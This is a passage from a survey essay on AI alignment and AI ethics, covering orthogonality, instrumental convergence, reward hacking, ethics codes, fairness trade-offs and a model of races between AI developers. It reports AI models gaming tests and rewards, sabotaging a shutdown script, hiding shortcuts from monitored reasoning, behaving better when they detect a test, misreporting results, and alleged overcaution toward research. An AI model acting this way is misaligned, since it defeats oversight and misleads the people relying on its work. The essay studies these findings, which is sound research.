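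He supported this with a story about a neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. The story may be a legend, but in 2018 researchers found a real example of this kind of error. A program for detecting pneumonia in X-rays relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken them.

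Hibbard had seen a draft of the chapter. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. In an email exchange he made the better objection that a machine able to rearrange a galaxy would have to be extremely intelligent, yet Yudkowsky assumed that the part of it that recognizes people would be absurdly stupid.

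This objection works only if the machine's growing knowledge also improves its goal. In Hibbard's plan, the reward comes from a recognizer that engineers build first and then leave unchanged. The machine could learn everything about human happiness and still get its reward from the recognizer's mistakes. A developer could try to update the goal as the machine learns, but would need a way to check that the new goal is right. People still disagree on roughly this point. Today's language models plainly understand most of what their users mean, but it is uncertain whether training makes them act on it.

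### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others developed the technical case over the following years. Its core is short:

1. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals. A very capable system could pursue almost anything.
2. For most goals, a system will do better if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off.
3. Training rewards what developers measure, which is never exactly what they mean.
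4. A very capable system may therefore end up with a goal that nobody intended, and with reasons to resist correction.

None of these steps depends on the developer's character. A kind developer and a greedy one who use the same training method and measurements get the same system. Character matters before and after these steps, when someone decides whether to build the system, how long to test it and whether to release it.

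Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the first step the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper. By intelligence he meant skill at finding means to an end. For example, programmers have adapted Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, to a variant in which players win by losing all their pieces. The adapted program searches for moves in much the same way, but with nearly the opposite goal. Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and want to do it. It might discover what is right, but people often know that without acting on it, and it is hard to see why a machine could not be the same.

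The thesis covers only what is possible. It gives no reason to think that a system trained on human writing and human judgments will end up with a bizarre goal, and critics are right that counting conceivable goals doesn't show which of them training produces. The third step of the argument has to show why training would produce such a goal.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued for the second step in a 2008 paper, and Bostrom later called it instrumental convergence. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee doesn't need to fear death to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Wiener had worried that people might not know in time when to switch a machine off, whereas here the machine has a reason to stop them. That reason is weak for a small, short job and stronger for a system that plans over months and can act in many ways.

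Real models provide some evidence for this. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. This looks like instrumental convergence, but it may equally be a habit from training that rewarded the model for finishing problems and not for letting itself be interrupted. In that case it is an example of the third step.

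### When the measure and the goal differ

Suppose a conscientious developer wants an AI system to repair faulty software. The developer cares about how many of the users' requests the software handles correctly, but can't measure that during training, so the system's reward is the share of ten test cases that the software passes. The first of these numbers is the true value and the second is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. The system can do three things:

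| Action | Proxy: share of tests passed | True value: share of users' requests handled |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the software alone and report the fault | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Repair most of the fault | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Replace the software with a list of the ten expected answers | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The third action earns the highest reward, though it is the worst one for the users. Each time the system tries it, training will make it more likely, even though the developer is honest, the tests are accurate and the system is working as designed. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines a hack as a proxy score of at least 0.8 with a true score below 0.1, which fits this example.

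The developer can have someone review the results. Suppose the reviewer catches a fraction *p* of the fake repairs and gives them zero. A fake repair then earns 1 − *p* on average, so it still scores higher than the honest repair whenever *p* is below 0.30. On a harder problem, where the best honest repair passes only four tests in ten, the reviewer has to catch more than 60% of the fakes for the honest repair to score higher. The incentive to fake a repair is therefore strongest on the hardest problems, where a reviewer is also most likely to lack the necessary expertise.

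Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no tests to run. For these, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models that anyone can download. Each model had to choose between a good answer and one written to exploit its weaknesses. On average, the models chose the good answer in about 68% to 84% of the pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. In a category called "hedge stripping", one model chose the good answer in only 21% of the pairs, so it would have rewarded a system for sounding more certain than it should. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

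Watching how the system reaches its results can catch some shortcuts, because many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and the shortcuts they take often appear in it. But penalizing those shortcuts does not change the reward for a shortcut that never appears in the reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose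 from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 by the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

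The cause was a kind of human mistake that the field already knew about. Researchers at OpenAI had warned in 2025 that penalizing a model's stated intentions can teach it to hide them. Better checks on the training setup might have prevented the accident, so the responsibility framing explains part of it. But nobody at Google wanted a model that conceals its shortcuts, and they meant the penalty to make the model behave better. Like everyone else, Google's engineers could penalize only the signs of shortcuts that they were able to detect.

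### Aligned to whom?

Many people first respond to the idea of alignment by asking whose aims the system will pursue. People disagree about religion, politics and right and wrong, and an AI that does exactly what one company or government wants may be very bad for everyone else. On this view, the technical case leaves out the most important choice.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that the question is moot at present because "humanity isn't able to get any particular goals into an AI". Choosing the right values is a problem they "would love to have". They argue that until someone can instill a chosen goal, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would kill the virtuous and the wicked alike, whoever built it.

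Yudkowsky and Soares also think the question is harmful. If leaders believe that whoever first builds a superintelligence will decide what it does, they will race to build it. They call it "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". Samuel had also denied that a machine is a genie, but he meant it as reassurance. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree to halt development, which people with quite different values could accept because nearly all want to live.

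They call their own answer to the question coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would look for what people would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, counting all living humans. But they don't want anyone to delay a ban by arguing about the question, including about their own proposal.

Their reply is strong if control is all or nothing and failure kills everyone, because two countries then gain little from arguing over who will control a system that neither can control. It is much weaker if control improves by degrees. Companies already shape how their models answer questions about abortion or elections, and the models follow these instructions well enough for the companies' choices to matter to users. If engineers learn to control far more powerful systems, there may be no clear moment when the question of who should control them begins to matter,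 and whoever controls them by then may not want to reopen it. So there is a good case for working out who should decide before anyone can carry out the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this work must not get in the way of a ban, but it can be done without hindering one.

### Whether present models do what their makers intend

Many AI developers reject the premise of that reply. Current assistants usually do roughly what their makers intended, as anyone who uses one can see. Earlier critics of the technical case expected something like this, since models that learn from human writing also learn much about what people mean by a request. The recent evidence is mixed but has improved.

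In 2025, Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against the engine Stockfish, which they had no hope of beating. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that o3 hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, and that the older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. A person would normally take "win" to mean winning by the rules of chess. Ward emphasizes that nothing malfunctioned and that a person could switch off the safeguards in this and later cases, so the result also supports a complaint about the people running the systems.

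*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) covers five sets of tests in which models work through long tasks. Reward hacking generally increased from one release to the next, as pessimists would expect if more capable systems find more loopholes, but then fell sharply with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The safety company Gray Swan published similar results in December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring or crossed a boundary in 0.8% of Gray Swan's scenarios, and the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, so the comparison is not quite fair, but a gap that large suggests some companies know how to prevent much of this behavior and others either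 don't or have not made it a priority.

Some remedies are easy to implement. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested eight models with a written policy and a channel for reporting that a task was defective. Reward hacking fell from 23.6% to 5.3% of attempts and stopped completely in six of the models. The other two were Gemini models. A company that leaves out such a simple measure can hardly blame the consequences on the limits of current science.

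The evidence against the optimists is just as recent. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding models faced hard problems they had not seen before, in an environment secured against leaks. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out. They searched the project's history for the official fix, recovered deleted data and looked through the computer's files for hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, as the arithmetic of the software example would predict. The researchers think the models learned to do this in training environments where such searches succeeded, and kept doing it where the searches failed. The experiment did not include OpenAI's GPT models, which are among the best on Gray Swan's list.

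Low scores can also mislead when a model may recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But in one test where Fable 5.2 often cheated, adding a sentence that said the test measured behavior cut the rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. In some runs Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers that its solution used. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work. If they hold up, some of the recent progress may consist of models behaving well when they think someone is measuring them, which would be another case of the proxy problem.

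Taken literally, the claim that nobody can get any particular goal into an AI is too strong for the models of 2026. Developers can make honest work much more common, and they are getting better at it, but they don't yet have a good account of why their methods work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, says that qualitative arguments still dominate discussion of why training makes some traits more common, and it proposes a way to measure the pressures involved. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, probing a model for signs that it had learned to exploit its reward predicted frequent hacking about 40 training steps ahead, which could serve as an early warning. Most of this engineering progress concerns systems whose work people can still check, so a falling rate of cheating on coding tests is only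 modest evidence about the uncheckable systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Bostrom's children

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than any other to make the technical case known. It sets out orthogonality and instrumental convergence at length, and gives examples of goals that go wrong when a machine fulfills them literally. A machine told to make people smile, for instance, might paralyze their faces into permanent grins. Yet near the end Bostrom compares humanity to "small children playing with a bomb" and describes a mismatch between the power of the plaything and "the immaturity of our conduct", a contrast similar to the one General Bradley drew in 1948.

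The two accounts are compatible, and people who hold the technical view need something like both. The four steps explain why a very capable system would be dangerous in anyone's hands, but not why anyone would build it before knowing how to make it safe. Explaining that requires an account of how people behave. Bostrom writes that a sensible child holding a bomb would put it down and fetch an adult, but that there are many children, each with a trigger, and no adult in sight. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a chapter on how people ignore disasters, with the *Titanic* and Chernobyl as examples. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education program at the University of Texas, said in its discussion of their book that it was qualified to assess only the claims in that chapter.

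Still, Bostrom uses "immaturity" differently from Bradley. Bradley's infants had a working weapon but lacked the ethics to control it. Becoming kinder would not make Bostrom's children safe, because they still wouldn't know how to defuse the bomb. He recommends a "bitter determination to be as competent as we can", as if preparing for a difficult exam.

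## Ethics principles and engineering problems, 2016 to 2022

Bostrom asked for competence, but *Superintelligence* contained few experiments for engineers to run. Amodei, Olah and four colleagues proposed some in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The researchers, most of them at Google Brain or OpenAI, thought talk of extreme scenarios tended to become speculative and imprecise, so they set superintelligence aside and wrote about accidents. In an accident, a system built for one task does harm that its designer did not expect.

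In the same years, companies, governments and professional bodies published lists of ethical principles for AI. Each kind of work had its own researchers and conferences, and by 2022 people commonly spoke of two fields, AI safety and AI ethics.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues named five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
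- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody has time to check everything the robot throws away, so it has to learn from a few checks that people want their phones back but not their candy wrappers.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out new ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot learned its job in a factory, and the harsh cleaners that worked there ruin the office.

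Reward hacking has since become something that companies measure routinely. Side effects are just as instructive, because the obvious remedies fail in interesting ways.

Suppose a robot's reward depends only on moving a box across the room. If a vase is in the way, knocking it over saves a second and doesn't reduce the reward. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the robot may then damage the wall or short out a socket, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone.

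A more general remedy is to penalize change itself. If *s*₀ is the state of the room at the start and *s* is its state now, the designer can set

reward = progress with the box − λ × *d*(*s*, *s*₀),

where *d* measures how different the two states are and λ sets how much the difference matters. Unfortunately, this penalizes the robot for changes that other people make, so it gains by stopping someone from hanging up a coat. The designer can instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always harmless, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box. The choice of *d* matters too, since a spinning fan is either perfectly constant or always changing, depending on how one describes it.

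Another idea is to limit the robot's influence, measured by how much information its choice of action carries about what happens next. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the robot very little influence, a single bit, because it can only press the button or not. The penalty could even lead the robot to smash the vase at once, so that it no longer has the power to break it later.

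Amodei and colleagues rejected the view that a bad objective just shows the incompetence of whoever wrote it, because similar failures had turned up in so many fields. In one case, an evolutionary program meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They thought such failures had general causes, such as goals that a system can observe only imperfectly, and that researchers could study those causes.

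This version of the technical framing did not depend on any forecast about superintelligence, so a skeptic could accept all of it and still doubt that AI would ever threaten humanity. The researchers, however, expected the same problems to grow more serious as systems became more autonomous.

### Eighty-four sets of principles

The Asilomar AI Principles were among the best-known of the early codes. They came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Each of the 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of the participants. One principle is that the designers and builders of advanced AI are responsible for shaping its moral implications. Another is that highly autonomous systems should have goals that align with human values. The list therefore contains both framings, although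 aligning a system, unlike accepting responsibility, takes more than a developer's decision to do it.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 AI ethics documents, including the Asilomar list. No database of such documents existed, so they started from four web pages that collected links, ran six Google searches and followed references from one document to another. They added documents until April 23, 2019. To be included, a document had to be in one of five European languages, be issued by an institution and take a moral position on what people should do. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two researchers then grouped the tags into 11 principles. Of the documents, 88% appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies issued 18.

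No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Only 13 mentioned dignity, and only six mentioned solidarity.

The agreement was largely in wording. Jobin and colleagues found that the drafters disagreed about what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. For example, few of the 60 documents that invoked responsibility defined it. Some drafters assigned it to developers or designers, others to institutions or to the industry. Several insisted that only humans can ultimately be responsible, while one company's code proposed holding AI itself accountable in a human-like way.

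The remedies also varied with the issuer. To make AI more transparent, companies mostly suggested technical tools, while data protection offices and nonprofits mainly suggested audits. Some remedies conflicted. For instance, developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but people who control their own data may refuse to supply it.

### Who decides, and what nobody may question

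*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) examined seven statements from December 2015 to May 2018 for what their drafters took for granted, which a count of principles cannot show. The issuers included OpenAI; the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded; and Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras. In a frame analysis, Greene tagged passages and developed a set of themes, which Hoffmann and Stark reviewed.

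The researchers found that the statements left decisions to experts, mainly technical ones and sometimes lawyers. The Partnership on AI, for example, planned one kind of engagement for experts and another for "other stakeholders". In the researchers' words, "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." The statements called for moral scrutiny of how engineers design a system, but not of the business decisions behind it.

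The ethics principles also treated the arrival of AI as inevitable, which left building it better as the only ethical choice. The Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups drafted, came closest to an exception, saying that companies "should consider not deploying" a system if the risk of discrimination was too high. Axon's chief executive said that the company's ethics board could not veto its products.

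Greene and colleagues chose only seven statements, and other readers might have found different themes. But their analysis makes it harder to contrast ethics with engineering, because the statements proposed, in Hardin's terms, a technical solution to a moral problem. The statements attributed harm to bad design caused by poor ethics, and they made designers responsible for fixing it.

### Testing a code on developers

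Codes of ethics are meant to change what people do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, does this. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with access to the full text.

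Everyone then faced the same 11 dilemmas, such as whether to take company data home on a personal drive. For each, they could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, either among students or among professionals.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

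This result is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect large enough to change the answers of roughly a quarter of them. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general reminder. Participants also said what they would do in an imaginary job, where nobody could fire them or use the code against them later. Several earlier studies in other professions found that people who saw a code made fewer unethical choices, although some found no effect.

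In a more encouraging side result, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the researchers asked afterward whether they had recognized any news stories, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the story influenced them. Still, McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from a well-known disaster than from a list of principles.

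### Ethics washing and the European guidelines

Some critics thought companies wrote ethics codes mainly to avoid regulation, which they called "ethics washing". Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, used the term in the title of a 2018 essay that described ethics as an escape from regulation. Outsiders can rarely establish whether a company had this motive. Luke Munn, a media scholar, made a criticism that applies even to codes written sincerely. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, he objected that most statements were vague and often had no means of enforcement.

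Google's AI principles of June 2018 show why enforcement matters. They were specific on some points, listing applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons. But because the commitment was voluntary, Google needed nobody's permission to remove that list in February 2025.

The best-known dispute about ethics washing took place in the European Union. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and accountability, but compliance was voluntary.

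Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, attacked the result in a newspaper article that month. He and a colleague had been responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote that others in the group had objected to the phrase, and that the final text only listed such uses as concerns. He also complained that the group had only four ethicists and that industry had too much influence, but he still thought the guidelines were the best in the world.

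Defenders of such codes see them as preparation for law, and later events in Europe support this view. The EU AI Act of 2024 cites the group's guidelines in its preamble and makes several of their requirements binding for high-risk systems. It also prohibits some kinds of social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, another of them, because it excludes military uses.

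This sequence counts against the strongest version of the charge, that ethics takes the place of law. It does not prove that the guidelines led to the Act, and companies had several years of voluntary rules in the meantime. The United States produced more of the 84 documents than any other country, but Congress had passed no comparable statute by late 2026. A code may help legislators who already intend to pass a law, and may give other legislators a reason not to pass one.

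### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often researchers in the two fields write papers together. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keyword lists to classify each paper as safety, ethics or both, and classified authors by their papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of co-authors also linked the fields less often than expected by chance. Of the pairs with one author from each field, 16.9% were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

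The camps are less separate than the first figure suggests, since 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a small elite, because 88.1% of the shortest paths between them run through the best-connected 5% of authors. But the share was 86.4% with shuffled labels, so it mostly reflects how co-author networks work rather than anything particular to safety or ethics.

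For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) gathered 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field's ideas. They checked 272 of the scores by hand. Of all the papers, 95.4% counted as "disengaged". That label is a little unfair, because a paper on why robots slip on wet floors has no particular reason to discuss racial bias. A more telling result is that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field at all. Only 32 papers, fewer than 1%, set out to reject the other field's view of the problem.

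Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what people disagree about when they argue over AI risk. They analyzed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into present facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and find the root disagreements, meaning those that did not depend on another disagreement. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

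On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 25.7% were about forecasts, and only 11.1% were about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, but there were too few of those to be sure.

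If this is right, moral improvement would not settle most of the argument about extinction, because the two sides already want the same thing. They would need to know more about how the technology behaves. But guests on a technology podcast are an odd sample, and the study compared optimists with pessimists rather than safety researchers with ethicists. Two people who both dread extinction may also disagree about how much to give up now to make it less likely, and that question may never come up in a friendly interview.

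*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be less worried because they haven't encountered the arguments, or they may not have studied them because they already found the idea of catastrophe implausible.

### The mathematics of bias

The technical and responsibility framings correspond poorly to the division between safety and ethics researchers. This is partly because "ethics" in these years often meant bias and accountability, and some of the hardest questions about bias are mathematical.

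In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit another crime. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it had wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were equally reliable for both groups. Both statements can be true, as an invented example shows:

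| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Share of those who won't reoffend but get flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

In both groups, 80% of the people the program flags will reoffend, and it flags 80% of those who will. But a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no program that sometimes flags people wrongly can make all three of these percentages equal for both.

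A perfectly fair-minded developer would face the same limit. The theorem shows that somebody has to choose which percentage to equalize and whether a court should use such a program at all, but it does not determine the answers, which are moral choices.

Facial recognition divided people within AI ethics in a similar way. After researchers found that commercial systems made more mistakes on darker faces, Microsoft treated the errors as an engineering fault and improved its system's accuracy across skin tones. Greene and colleagues quote the technologist Nabil Hassein, who asked "whose interests would truly be served" by systems that identify Black people reliably. Hassein thought a system that worked well could be a greater threat, because the police could use it.

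Safety research also overlaps with ethics. Amodei and colleagues had listed fairness, privacy and transparency as problems closely related to their own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the few papers that join the two fields are especially likely to concern human values, often applying a safety technique to an ethical question. An early example is Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in December 2022. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a short written list of principles, and further training then rewards the answers that fit the list better. The developers still have to choose the principles and find out whether the model follows them when nobody is checking.

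## Competition between developers and the limits of good character

Finding out how an AI model behaves when nobody is checking takes time, and a developer who takes that time may lose to one who doesn't. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016, presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on precautions, though none wants a disaster. The danger depends partly on how the teams feel about each other, which is a matter of human responsibility, and partly on how much precautions slow them down, which is a technical matter.

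### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety effort *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

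Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader makes effort *s*, the trailing team can overtake only by keeping its own effort just below *s* − *D*, which is then roughly its chance of succeeding safely. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the trailing team values that prospect at *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore accepts losing if

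*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. So the safest effort the leader can sustain is *D*/*e*, or 1 if that ratio is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. When enmity is below 1 the teams may also settle at a lower effort, so *D*/*e* is the best they can hope for rather than a forecast.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, a leader who puts an effort of 0.5 into precautions can be beaten by a rival whose effort is just under 0.2. The rival makes that choice because it values losing at zero, so an almost 20% chance of its own success is better. The leader then cuts its effort to get back in front, the rival cuts again, and this continues until the leader is down to 0.3 and the rival has no precautions left to give up. The leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster. This is a clear example of structural risk, because neither team wanted a disaster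 and each responded sensibly to the other.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how dangerous the race is on average if chance decides each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
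|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams add to the danger because the top two are likely to be closer together, so the leader has less room to take precautions without being overtaken. More surprisingly, knowing where rivals stand can also add to the danger. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions or lose, whereas a team that has no idea where it stands gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting them, and risks ruining a project that might have won anyway.

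There are exceptions. If enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. Adding teams reduces the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than one.

This is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open. The companies already release models that their rivals can test, so the last row of the table is probably closest to their situation. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and trust could help lower enmity.

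### Goodwill, cheaper safety and missing knowledge

The published model assumes that a team gives up one unit of capability for each unit of safety, and that a team that takes every precaution is certain to succeed. To cover cases where these assumptions don't hold, this section adds two quantities that are not in the paper: *k*, the capability a team gives up per unit of safety, and *a*, the chance that a team that takes every precaution succeeds. Both equal 1 in the published model.

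A team's score is now *c* − *ks*, so the trailing team has to keep its effort below *s* − *D*/*k* to win. Its AI turns out safe with probability *a* × *s*, and so does the leader's. Because *a* multiplies the trailing team's prospects whether it wins or loses, it cancels out of the comparison and doesn't affect how much effort anyone makes. It does affect what the effort achieves:

chance of a safe outcome = *a* × the smaller of 1 and *D*/(*k* × *e*).

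With a lead of 0.3, four cases show what each quantity does:

| | Enmity *e* | Cost of safety *k* | Chance that full effort succeeds *a* | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Friendlier rivals | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Bitter rivals with cheaper safety | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Friendly rivals who lack the knowledge | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The second case best supports the hope that good character can make AI safer. With the same technology and the same lead, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 0.30 to 0.75 because the teams mind less about losing. Armstrong and colleagues write that "friendly teams make friendly AIs," and they recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

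But low enmity is an unusual virtue, because honest people who dread disaster can still be bitter rivals. It requires a team not to care very much whether it wins, and founders of AI companies are not known for that. A high *e* can also come from a moral judgment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A decent person might well agree, and the formula would give that person the same high *e* as someone who hates losing.

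Lowering *e* also does not require anyone to become a better person. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same race model to a promise by developers to share any enormous profits from AI. A team that will get part of its rival's profits loses less if it comes second.

In the third case, the rivals are as bitter as ever, but engineers have halved the cost of safety, and the chance of a safe outcome doubles. This kind of progress helps people who have not improved at all, as Weinberg hoped technological fixes would. Some of it is already available, such as the written policy and reporting channel that sharply reduced reward hacking, which can't have cost much.

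Other precautions do hurt a developer commercially. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that the developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of sabotaging his machine learning research and now sends that work to rival models. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about AI research when serving them, but said that it had limited some AI research skills when training Claude Fable 5.2. Those limits may make people safer, but they lose the company some customers. Delaying a release is also expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Amodei said the company had held its Mythos model back for four months.

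The fourth case is the one that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. The rivals are so friendly that they take every precaution they know of, and they still fail 60% of the time. Only research that raises *a* would improve their chances, since making them friendlier or their precautions cheaper would not help. Goodwill still matters, because bitter rivals with the same gap in their knowledge would have only a 0.12 chance of a safe outcome, but it can't raise that chance above 0.40.

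### What the model leaves out

In the model, someone always builds the AI. Teams choose how carefully to race but can't decline to race or agree to stop, so the model excludes the restraint that Jonas and Joy wanted. This matters most in the fourth case, where even the teams' best effort would fail six times in ten. People who knew those odds might refuse to continue, and because the model excludes that choice, its results don't show whether good character would have saved them.

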